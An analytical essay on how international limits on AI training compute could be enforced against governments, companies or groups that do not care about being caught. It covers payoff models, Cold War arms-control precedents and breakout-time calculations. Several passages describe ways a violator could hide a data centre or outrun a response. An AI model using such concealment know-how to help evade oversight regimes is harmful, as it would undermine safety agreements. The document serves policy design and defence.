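# Enforcing limits on AI computing power against actors who do not care about being caught

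## Compute limits and the steps from detection to response

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models, or the chips that supply it. A compute limit is a rule against training a model with more than a set amount of processing power, or against keeping more than a set number of chips outside official monitoring. Researchers have drafted several international agreements around such limits, mostly because they fear that developers will build AI systems nobody can control.

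The drafts rely heavily on monitoring. A state has a reason not to build a secret data centre if it expects inspectors to find it and expects to be punished. That reason doesn't apply to a government that breaks the limit openly, a company that treats the fine as a business expense, or a group that no penalty can reach. Stopping these actors takes measures other than better detection, and researchers have written much less about those measures.

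### Why limits fall on computing power

To train a model, a computer processes huge quantities of data and gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters. The unit for counting this arithmetic is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication. FLOP/s means the number of these operations per second. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, performs about 989 trillion per second at 16-bit precision. Analysts compare clusters of different chips by converting them into "H100-equivalents".

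Governments care about what a model can do, so a limit on abilities would suit them better than a limit on training compute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would also prefer to limit abilities. But nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and after training the dangerous system may already exist. A developer can, however, estimate how many FLOP a training run will use before it starts.

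Chips are also physical goods, so they are easier to find and withhold than the other ingredients of AI. Ten thousand H100s draw about ten megawatts and need cooling equipment to match. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how narrow the supply chain is. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed to produce them, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. A coalition that controls those few suppliers can keep chips from a buyer. Algorithms have no such bottleneck, and better ones can make up for missing chips, so Scher and colleagues also propose restrictions on research.

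### What a threshold looks like

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a full treaty that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must submit its code and data in advance, and on-site inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing. Below 10²², anyone may train freely. A separate ceiling of 10²³ covers further training of models that existed before the treaty. Many of those models already exceed the main limit, and their developers have released them for download, so no government could recall them.

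The rules also require any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Governments have 120 days to find these clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of what each contains. They must then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips.

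The hardware rule helps enforce the training rule. Sixteen H100s at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and would need about two years to reach the banned 10²⁴. Reaching it sooner requires a cluster large enough that the treaty requires its owner to declare it.

Scher and colleagues call their figures guesses, and other authors propose different limits. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which set a ceiling on training compute: one at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵, and two at 10²⁷, a thousandfold range. Choosing a ceiling is difficult partly because the compute needed to reach a given level of capability keeps falling. The draft treaty's commentary uses an estimate that it falls threefold each year, so a fixed ceiling permits more capable models over time.

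Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported this in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. A ban at 10²⁷ FLOP would not have applied to those models, though both proposals with that ceiling would require a licence from 10²⁵ upwards. Anthropic has recommended since June that regulation of large developers' models start at 10²⁵.

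### How monitors find a violation

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts monitoring methods by whose cooperation they need. A government acting alone can search satellite and infrared images for large data centres, look for unusual electricity use, follow chips through customs and bank records, and reward whistleblowers. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers need the consent of the suspected state. Chips that report their own location, or send a notice when someone uses them for a forbidden purpose, need the manufacturers' help. Most treaty proposals include chip registries, which inspectors can compare with what they find on site.

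How easily a site can be detected depends mainly on its size. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look odd on a building of 2,000 square metres. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the chillers resemble those of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100-equivalents fit inside a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites nobody has tried to hide are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and much harder to detect below that. The figure rests on one open study, in which an image classifier found every data centre above ten megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may well be able to detect sites that this classifier would miss.

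A violator can also make a data centre harder to find. Wasil and colleagues mention building it underground, pumping its waste heat into a large body of water, and placing it inside a power plant. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that such efforts could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They estimate that, of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, on the order of a million have no traceable owner.

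### From detection to response

All of this is verification, the procedures parties use to check that others are keeping an agreement. Enforcement is action that stops, reverses or penalises a violation, and it can start only after four steps. The first is detection, in which somebody learns that a violation has probably occurred. The second is attribution, which establishes who carried it out and who is legally responsible. An authorised body must then formally find that the facts amount to a breach. Lastly, governments must decide how to respond before they can act.

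Suppose a country has joined an agreement with the draft treaty's limits, and a company there installs 10,000 H100s in a hall on the grounds of an aluminium smelter. The company plans a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the permitted maximum. With the chips working at half their peak speed, the run would take a little over three weeks.

A data hall at a smelter may go unnoticed. Smelters also draw power day and night, so an analyst could infer little from another ten megawatts of steady load, and cooling equipment attracts less attention on a big industrial site than on a small office block.

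Suppose an engineer reports the hall in the first week. The company replies that it only rents out the machines, its customer turns out to be a shell company with an address abroad, and the government says it knew nothing. The draft treaty forbids each party to permit such runs in its jurisdiction, so the government will have to explain itself whether or not it knew. But the other parties will want to treat a government that missed the project differently from one that paid for it.

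A formal finding needs evidence that the chips were training a model above the limit, rather than running an existing model, which the draft allows. Satellite images can't settle this, so inspectors have to go inside. In the draft, an Executive Council approves "challenge inspections" of suspected sites. Its initial members are the United States and China, and its proactive decisions need consensus, so either one could probably hold up an inspection of a friendly country. The host country could also refuse to let inspectors in. The draft does make a finding easier by presuming that unauthorised development beyond the limits aims at superintelligence, which avoids a dispute over the company's intentions.

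Even if a violation is found, the parties have to agree on a response, and those that trade heavily with the country involved will want a mild one. The response also has to take effect in time. Sanctions that begin to hurt after six months can't stop a training run that ended in week four, or remove the copies of the finished model that the company has since made at other sites.

If a government publicly announced a training run that exceeded the limit, other states would learn little more from satellites, registers and whistleblowers. Enforcement would depend on what those states were willing to do in response. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for catching covert violations "do not prevent overt violations". For overt violations, they turn to export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, disruption of the project.

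Most research on verification concentrates on the first step, detection. Wasil and colleagues define "verify" as the ability to detect non-compliance, ideally before the violator gains any meaningful advantage, and they leave the choice of responses to future work. Koopmanschap and Barten have "enforcement" in their subtitle, but they also stop at detection and leave out what should trigger a response and what would make it deter anyone. Only four of the eight proposals they survey include a kill switch for the chips, one of the few measures that could halt a run already under way.

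There are decent reasons to start with detection. Wasil and colleagues point out that states are more likely to agree to rules they can check. It is also easier to study how well a satellite can identify a cooling tower than to work out who would confront a major power over what it finds. But the resulting literature is detailed on how to catch a violator and thin on what to do next.

### International agreements in December 2026

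No binding international limit on AI compute appears to be in force as of early December 2026. The closest equivalents are recent understandings between the United States and China, which fall well short of one. After Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September, Washington announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Neither includes verification or enforcement, or amounts to arms control, according to an analysis in War on the Rocks, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

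In November the two presidents met again, in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation that uses AI. VOA noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

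On 30 November British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI. He wants the G20 group of large economies to sign it at a summit in November 2027, the Associated Press reported in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The official announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), lists four guardrails: human control of AI systems, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and use for good rather than harm. None of them limits compute. Trump has dismissed the need for any international guardrails.

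AI companies are also discussing limits that may not use compute at all. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that each company stop at common limits until it reaches a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. The limits would rest partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal on Anthropic's behalf but listed drawbacks, chiefly that the later stages of training can greatly improve a model's abilities without changing its loss. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a better loss than its o3 model but scores 137 against o3's 149 on an index of general capability, figures from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. A cap on loss alone would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Pachocki's plan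 also depends on each company keeping its own promise.

The firmest cross-border restrictions on compute are unilateral. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers can get under a US licence. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its controls further, including on chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, as the Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China has made no commitments under these rules. To the extent that they work, they do so by keeping the chips away from the buyer.

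## What it means to be indifferent to detection

An actor is indifferent to detection if expecting inspectors to catch it would not change its decision about whether to violate the limits. A government can strongly dislike sanctions and still be indifferent in this sense, because it has decided that the model it wants to train is worth them. The definition also covers a government that does not want to train a large model and would comply without inspectors, but enforcement policy does not need to address that case.

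### A payoff model

Economists often treat law-breaking as a comparison between a gain and an expected loss, an approach that Gary Becker made standard with a 1968 article on crime and punishment. Let B be what the actor gains from a violation. Let p be the chance that somebody detects it, q the chance that a response follows detection, and L the loss that the response would cause. The actor violates when the gain exceeds the expected loss:

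B > p × q × L

Dividing by qL gives the detection rate that inspectors must reach to deter it:

p* = B / (qL)

If B/(qL) is above 1, the actor will violate even when detection is certain, so no amount of monitoring will change its decision. An actor is therefore indifferent to detection whenever its gain, B, is larger than qL, the loss it expects if caught.

Suppose a violation is worth 100 to the actor, in any units. If qL is 200, perhaps because detection has an even chance of leading to a loss of 400, inspectors need to detect half of all violations. Raising the detection rate from 40% to 60% would raise the expected loss from 80 to 120, and the actor would comply. If qL is only 40, the required rate is 250%, so even perfect monitoring would leave the actor with a net gain of 60. If qL is 0, the formula gives no required rate, because the actor keeps the full 100 whatever the inspectors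 find.

B, q and L are the actor's own estimates, and they may be badly wrong. The model assumes that the actor treats a certain loss of 10 and a one-in-ten chance of losing 100 as equally bad, which a cautious government would not. It also assumes that the actor keeps its gain after detection, which is false if the response stops the training run before it finishes.

### Iklé's question

Cold War arms controllers faced the same problem. In the early 1960s the great powers were arguing over how to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the largest American investment in arms control research was Project Vela, a programme on detection. Finkelstein (1962), in *Arms inspection*, put its budget at $60 million in a single year. Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought the debate was neglecting what would happen after a violation was detected. In *The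 Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection will not deter a violator unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. He brought the argument to a wider audience in January 1961 with a *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?"

Fred Iklé wrote in 1961 that even very high odds of detection will not deter a nation that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" (quoted in Roberts 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*). Governments should therefore study how an opponent might escape the penalty as closely as how it might evade inspectors.

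Each of Iklé's three verbs changes something in the payoff model. Discouraging a reaction lowers q. A state that has nuclear weapons, or supplies its neighbours with gas, can make them reluctant to act at all. Circumventing a reaction mostly lowers L, because the violator buys through third countries and loses less than the sanctions were meant to inflict. A violator with an ally on the body that votes on sanctions can circumvent them before they are imposed, which lowers q instead. Absorbing a reaction means accepting the loss because the gain is larger, or preparing so that the loss hurts less. A government that stockpiled chips and spare parts for two years before announcing a training run would have little to fear from an export ban.

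Iklé found most of the possible reactions to a violation weak. He thought world opinion counted for little because people forget quickly. Economic and political sanctions would work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and the injured country might drop them to protect policies it cared about more. He doubted that such sanctions would be viable without military measures. International organisations could help sustain the will to punish, but a violator could also exploit their weaknesses.

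Iklé divided the military measures into restorative and punitive ones. A restorative measure brings back the situation before the agreement. For a compute limit, that might mean that the other parties restart their own large training runs. He described the cheat's view of this as "heads you lose, tails we're even", and the payoff model gives the same result. If a response only cancels the gain, L equals B, so the required detection rate is B/(qB), or 1/q. Since q is at most 1, the requirement is met only if detection and response are both certain, and even then the violator breaks even.

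Punitive measures are meant to leave the violator worse off than if it had complied. For Iklé, they meant giving up negotiated restraint and spending more on arms, so that the violator had to fear a long-term reversal of its military position. If the violator is certain to face such a response and would lose twice what it gained, a detection rate of 50% is enough. But the enforcers must be ready for what Iklé called a "double sacrifice": a heavier defence burden and the risk of fiercer military competition. A violator can see this and may conclude that nobody will accept it. Doubling the severity of a threat while halving the chance that it is carried out leaves qL unchanged.

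When Roberts revisited the problem forty years later, the United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures since 1961, several treaties had their own compliance bodies, and governments had more ways to organise multilateral sanctions. Yet Roberts found few cases in which anyone had restored compliance without regime change in the violating state, and concluded that the problem had "changed hardly at all".

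Much of Roberts's explanation concerns q. The more members a treaty has, the more of them have nothing at stake in any particular violation. Middle Eastern members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty cared little about North Korea's breach of it, and East Asian states cared little about Iraq's weapons. Roberts also suspected that some governments disputed American evidence because arguing was more convenient than joining penalties. On Iraq, the permanent members of the UN Security Council were united at first, but some later put renewed oil trade ahead of disarmament.

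A compute agreement with many members could face similar trouble. It might do better in one respect, because governments that believed an uncontrolled AI system could endanger everyone would find it hard to treat a violation as somebody else's regional problem. It is unclear how many governments believe that, or would still believe it once sanctions started to cost them money.

### What inspection games assume

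Mathematicians have studied inspection since the same period. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes an inspection game as a model in which an inspector checks whether another party, which may have an interest in cheating, is keeping a legal obligation. The analyst looks for an inspection plan that ideally makes compliance that party's best choice. These models help an agency with few inspectors and many sites, but they assume that a violator has something to lose.

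*Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) models inspections at European stores for spent nuclear fuel. Inspectors may visit at the end of each of the first three quarters, and they check the full inventory at the end of the year. The operator gains d for each quarter its illegal activity goes undetected and loses b when inspectors find it. It therefore complies only if the expected number of quarters before detection is less than b/d.

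Suppose that both sides fix their plans at the start of the year and that every visit finds any violation under way. With one interim visit, its date chosen at random with the best probabilities, a violation lasts 1.83 quarters on average, so the loss has to be worth more than 1.83 quarters of gain. A second interim visit reduces that to 1.33 quarters. Visiting on all three dates reduces it to 1, the minimum for quarterly inspections.

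More inspection thus lowers the penalty needed, but never to zero. An operator that expects to lose less than one quarter's gain will violate under all of these schedules. Avenhaus and Krieger assume that b is positive, and acknowledge that in many applications analysts can estimate such payoffs only very roughly or not at all. They also recall a dispute at the International Atomic Energy Agency, where administrators wanted to use technical detection targets for several states with different incentives. The American statistician Carl Bennett remarked that the administrators were looking for "a technical solution of a political problem". In the payoff model each state has its own B, q and L, so a detection rate that deters one state may not deter another.

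In some of these games, detection also ends the violation. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses a party that may attempt several violations, such as thefts of nuclear material, at most one in each period. The game stops as soon as the inspector catches one. The model allows a penalty of zero. With four periods and a single inspection at a random time, a thief who plans three thefts and starts at once completes none if the inspector comes in the first period, one if in the second, two if in the third and all three if in the fourth. The average is 1.5, so the inspection halves the expected number of thefts even without a penalty.

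It does so only because the thief cannot carry on afterwards. If nobody stops him, he completes all three thefts no matter when the inspector comes. Von Stengel leaves out such a thief because an inspectee with a legal obligation "cannot openly declare that he will violate". That assumption is reasonable for a fuel store under international safeguards, but it excludes a government that announces a forbidden training run and dares the others to respond.

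### Indifference that a stronger response would cure

Some actors are indifferent to detection because they expect no serious response. In 1935 Hitler openly disavowed the limits that the Treaty of Versailles had placed on German forces. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) recounts that the Allies only objected verbally. Britain and France had tired of enforcing the treaty by 1927. Because a serious response was so unlikely, better intelligence about German rearmament would have added almost nothing to deterrence.

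Other actors do expect a penalty but accept it, as a company does when it budgets for fines. States can do the same. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 required the United States and the Soviet Union to place early-warning radars at the edge of their territory, facing outwards. In 1983 the Americans discovered a huge Soviet radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, 700 kilometres from the nearest border and facing the wrong way. American officials had thought such a violation very unlikely because they were nearly certain it would be detected. According to Koch and colleagues, the Soviets built the radar anyway because they assumed the American response would be acceptable.

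Soviet leaders had misjudged how firm the United States would be about the Krasnoyarsk radar. Two American administrations insisted for more than six years that it be completely dismantled, and in 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed. Had Moscow foreseen this firmness in 1980, it might never have started building the radar. Koch and colleagues think, however, that the Soviet Union might have held out longer under a different leader.

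In both situations qL is too small, and governments can try to raise it. Koch and colleagues recommend that governments decide in advance how they would respond to the likeliest violations, announce those intentions, and draw only red lines they are prepared to enforce. For a compute agreement, that could mean settling the sanctions before anyone has broken the rules, when no member knows whether the target will be one of its own trading partners.

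It is less clear whether this works against a determined state. In three of the four cases that Koch and colleagues studied, the violator generally cared far more about its programme than the enforcers cared about stopping it, which makes promises of a strong response hard to believe. They conclude that threatening military action may be the most effective inducement for such states. But deterrence had already failed in all four cases, so these cases cannot show how often threats prevent violations. Carrying out a threat can also backfire. Koch and colleagues judge that the American and British strikes on Iraq in 1998, a response to its obstruction of inspectors, were counterproductive.

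### Indifference that it would not cure

A bigger penalty does little to deter an actor that can finish its training run before anyone responds. Other states could still punish it afterwards, but the violator may use the finished model to discourage them, or they may see no point in costly sanctions that come too late to stop it. Suppose the violator would lose 400 if other states responded, and the chance of a response is 80% during the run but 10% once the model exists. A violator caught during the run expects to lose 320, but one that finishes first expects to lose only 40, so a gain of 100 would make the violation worthwhile. In this case, the parties would do better to decide faster than to increase the penalty.

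A larger penalty cannot deter an actor with nothing left to lose. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed this for people and companies that cause accidents. Someone with $30,000 in assets will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because a court cannot collect the rest. Similarly, an electricity company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses only because it can lose no more than $100 million itself. In his model, when the law makes parties pay for any harm they cause, those with few enough assets take no care, and above that point care increases with wealth.

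In the payoff model, L can then never exceed the actor's assets. If a company has assets worth 20 and stands to gain 100, the required detection rate is at least 500%, which is impossible, and a fine ten times larger would not lower it. The 10,000 H100s at the smelter would be worth some $310 million at 2025 prices, so their owner has plenty to lose if a government can seize them, but the shell company that rented them may own nothing. Similarly, a country already cut off from most trade has little trade left for other countries to threaten.

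The remedy is to make sure the actor has something at stake before it can do harm. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considers requiring actors to hold a minimum level of assets or to buy liability insurance. Both rules can improve decisions about risk, but they may also keep out responsible parties with little money. Insurance also weakens the incentive to be careful when the insurer cannot observe how careful its customer is. Poor parties are unlikely to buy enough insurance by choice, because much of the premium would cover losses they would never have had to pay. For someone with $30,000 who bought $100,000 of coverage, that share would be seven-tenths. Insurance is better suited to accidents than to deliberate violations, which insurers usually refuse to cover. For AI compute, a large deposit that the customer forfeits if it breaks the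 limit would be closer to what is needed.

Finally, some actors have aims that make them indifferent to any penalty. A sect that wants to bring about a catastrophe doesn't care about fines, and a small group of developers may not either if they are convinced that their system will soon make money and governments irrelevant. For such actors, L is close to zero however severe the punishment looks to everyone else, or B is so large that no penalty can outweigh it. Only denial works against them, which means keeping them from getting the necessary chips or switching the chips off.

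Analysts should be slow to classify governments as indifferent to detection. Saddam Hussein and Kim Jong-Il both sought compromise, at least temporarily, when they faced military threats, even though Koch and colleagues write that both believed the survival of their regimes was at stake. Rulers nearly always have an army, a territory and a position to lose, so a state that seems immune to all penalties may be immune only to those that others have been willing to impose.

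### Withdrawers, outsiders and governments without control

An actor's legal position affects q separately from its motives. A covert violator signs the agreement, breaks it and hides the violation. Hiding takes money and effort, which suggests that p matters to this actor, so better monitoring may deter it if qL is large enough. An open violator has accepted the same obligation but does not hide its violation, so p is 1 from the start and deterrence depends only on q and L.

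A state that leaves under the treaty's withdrawal clause is in a stronger position. It gives notice, waits out the required period and can then train any model it likes without breaching the treaty. Other governments can still restrict trade with it, but they cannot say they are punishing a violation, and some will use that as a reason not to take part.

States that never joined an agreement have no obligations under it. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 without breaking the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because neither was a member. Roberts notes that the permanent members of the Security Council agreed on the restraint they wanted from both countries, but that the United States found little or no support for economic penalties. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with outsiders by forbidding its members to sell them certain chemicals with both industrial and military uses.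 A compute agreement could treat AI chips the same way. Such a rule would bind the sellers, so it would not depend on the outsider fearing any consequences.

A government may also want to comply but be unable to make its own companies do so. Roberts raises doubts about Russia's "will and ability" to keep its promises on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and sanctions address only the will. Suppose the government in the smelter case had no inspectors and no register of chips. Sanctions on the country would mainly hurt people who had nothing to do with the data hall, and the company would still weigh its own gain against its own risk of punishment. Training the country's regulators might achieve more. However, a government that secretly approves of the project could claim that it is unable to stop it, and outsiders may find it difficult to tell whether the government is unable or unwilling.

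### Whether anyone is wholly indifferent

Even actors that violate limits openly usually hide something, which they would have no reason to do if they did not care about detection. Hitler's government greatly expanded its breaches of the Versailles limits in secret for two years before disavowing the limits in 1935. Koch and colleagues also found that fear of detection and response had some deterrent effect on Weimar Germany and Iraq. When inspectors exposed a violation, both tried to placate the enforcers with partial compliance. This evidence suggests that complete indifference is rare among states, and a policy that assumed all states were indifferent would mean abandoning monitoring that still does some good.

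But an actor can hide its preparations and still be indifferent, because the definition concerns whether it violates, and secrecy may only affect its chances of success. Consider a government that no penalty can hurt, so that L is 0, but whose project others might halt while it is under way. If they do halt it, the government gets nothing. Its expected gain is therefore:

(1 − pq) × B

Let B be 100, and let q now be the chance that others stop the project once they know about it, set at 50%. Building openly gives an expected gain of 50. Building in secret, with a 20% chance of detection, gives 90. The government goes ahead in either case, so it is indifferent to detection, but hiding raises its expected gain by 40, so it conceals the early work for fear of interruption.

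For such a government, early discovery matters only if someone is ready to act on it. Before the training run begins, other states can refuse to deliver chips, persuade a supplier to cancel, or cut off the cloud computing the project planned to rent. These measures become less useful as the chips arrive, and a government that already has enough chips gains little from further secrecy. It can then announce the project and try to finish before the others agree on what to do.

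## How quickly an open violator could finish

A government that has its chips and has stopped hiding needs only enough time to complete the training run. Its breakout time runs from the moment it stops complying until it finishes the prohibited activity. If the chips are already installed and working, a single division gives the answer:

breakout time = prohibited FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation)

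Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that they reach in practice. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Analysts often assume utilisation of about 40% for a large run.

An H100 peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, so 10,000 of them at 40% utilisation perform about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At that rate they reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, in about three days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take them about 290 days, and 100,000 chips would finish it in about 29 days.

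| H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

Real runs could be faster or slower than this. H100s are about twice as fast at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit. At the 8-bit speed, according to a comment on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI*, 200,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would perform 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months. But the formula covers only one successful run, and developers also use computing power for experiments and failed runs. A violator could do some of the experimenting beforehand, in runs small enough to be legal.

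*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train large models across several data centres with little loss of efficiency. If so, a state's breakout time would depend on its whole stock of chips rather than on its largest site.

An actor that still has to build a data centre needs longer. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), the fastest construction of a frontier facility so far took about four months, and the fastest schedule for a gigawatt-scale site is twelve months. Finke uses the four-month figure to set the notice period for leaving an agreement, because a member that sees an outsider start building will want to be free of its own obligations by the time the outsider finishes. The remaining members might prefer a longer notice period,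 because a departing state can build during those four months and start its training run on the day it leaves.

### Fitting a response into the time available

A response can stop the run only if:

detection time + decision time + time to take effect < breakout time

An open violator reduces the first term to zero by announcing what it is doing. Suppose a treaty body then needs three weeks to hear the evidence and vote, and the measure it chooses, such as cutting off foreign cloud services and spare parts, needs another two weeks to halt the project. The total is 35 days, which would stop a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 10,000 H100s more than eight months before it finished. On 100,000 H100s, the same run would have finished six days before the halt. A violator with 10,000 H100s that only wanted to pass 10²⁴ FLOP would finish in about three days, well before the vote.

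*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies a similar test to a pause agreed by two rival countries. If the country that is behind secretly resumes development, the leader must find out and restart its own programme before the other catches up. In Iklé's terms this response is restorative, because it resumes the race without stopping the violator.

In Gan's illustrative example, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, and a 32% chance of exposure within that time is enough to make cheating no more attractive than complying. A follower that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of success, which is the figure that matters for a government indifferent to detection. Cutting that chance to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either country in the example would be willing to pay for.

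### The nuclear precedents

Nuclear arms control experts have long distinguished between learning of a violation and having time to act on it. Gan cites a 1989 American assessment of START, the treaty on strategic nuclear weapons then under negotiation, which separated three tasks: collecting information, judging how much the cheating mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) bases its inspectors' deadlines on "conversion time", the time a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. The agency estimates seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form. It estimates one to three months for spent reactor fuel, because the state must first extract the plutonium, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

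The IAEA derives its timeliness goals from these estimates. Inspectors should be able to detect the diversion of unused plutonium or highly enriched uranium within one month, of the same materials in spent fuel within three months, and of low-enriched uranium within a year. The quarterly visits that Avenhaus and Krieger modelled match the three-month goal. But a state that diverted plutonium metal could finish its bomb parts weeks before the one-month deadline. The goals also cover only detection and include no set time for a decision or a response.

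The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran based its limits on how long other governments would need to respond to a violation. American officials wanted Iran to need at least a year to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb, up from an estimated two to three months. The year was meant to give other governments time to confirm a violation, argue about it, and then impose sanctions or use force. To achieve this, the deal cut Iran's installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100 and capped its stock of low-enriched uranium at 300 kilograms.

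Breakout time for a centrifuge plant is calculated much as it is for a cluster of chips. The enrichment work needed for a bomb is divided by the plant's capacity, so removing centrifuges lengthens breakout time. If the violator already has partly enriched uranium, less work remains and breakout time is shorter. Existing models can give an AI developer a similar head start. The draft treaty's ceiling for training them further is only 10²³ FLOP, which 10,000 H100s would pass in about seven hours.

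After the United States left the nuclear deal in 2018, Iran installed better centrifuges and rebuilt its stock of enriched uranium. In early 2023, a senior Pentagon official estimated that Iran could produce enough material for one bomb in about 12 days. IAEA inspectors were still visiting the enrichment plants, so other governments could see this time shrinking, but the inspections gave them no more time to respond. Iran would still have needed months more to build a usable weapon from the uranium. An AI developer faces no comparable step and can start using a model soon after training ends.

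### How progress shortens the time

The enrichment work needed for a bomb hardly changes from year to year, but the compute needed for a given AI capability falls quickly. The threefold annual fall in the draft treaty's commentary comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a December 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues, estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability halves in seven and a half months at the threefold rate and in under five months at the sixfold rate.

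If a capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, 10,000 H100s would take 290 days to reach it. If the compute required falls sixfold a year, the same chips would need about 48 days in one year's time and about 8 days in two years' time. A treaty body that takes 35 days to respond would have ample time today but would be too late in two years, even if the violator never bought another chip.

Progress is sometimes faster than average. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Another such invention would cut 290 days to 40, perhaps with little warning. The pace may also be increasing. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in November 2026 that Anthropic was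 developing its models around twice as fast as a year earlier.

Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Kaplan as adding that many used considerably less, and notes that the 10²⁶ figure includes the later stages of training. An actor with 100,000 H100s and Anthropic's methods could therefore train a model like these in less than a month.

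Vladimir Nesov, another forum member, replied to backslashN that "most" may leave out the largest models. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest models, may have needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that newer methods could reduce this to 10²⁶. On 100,000 H100s, this would take 87 days with the old methods and 29 with the new ones.

Most potential violators do not have Anthropic's methods. According to IT之家, Sam McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. The company has an obvious commercial reason to keep the details secret, but some agreements would make such methods public. One is Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a pause between the United States and China. Its rationale for publishing algorithmic advances is that monitors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. backslashN worries that unmonitored clusters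 may soon be large enough. Even if monitoring were perfect, an open violator could use the published methods on chips that everyone knows it has.

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has also grown, by about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If a violator's own capacity grew at that rate while algorithms improved sixfold, its breakout time for a fixed capability would fall fifteenfold in a year, from 290 days to 19.

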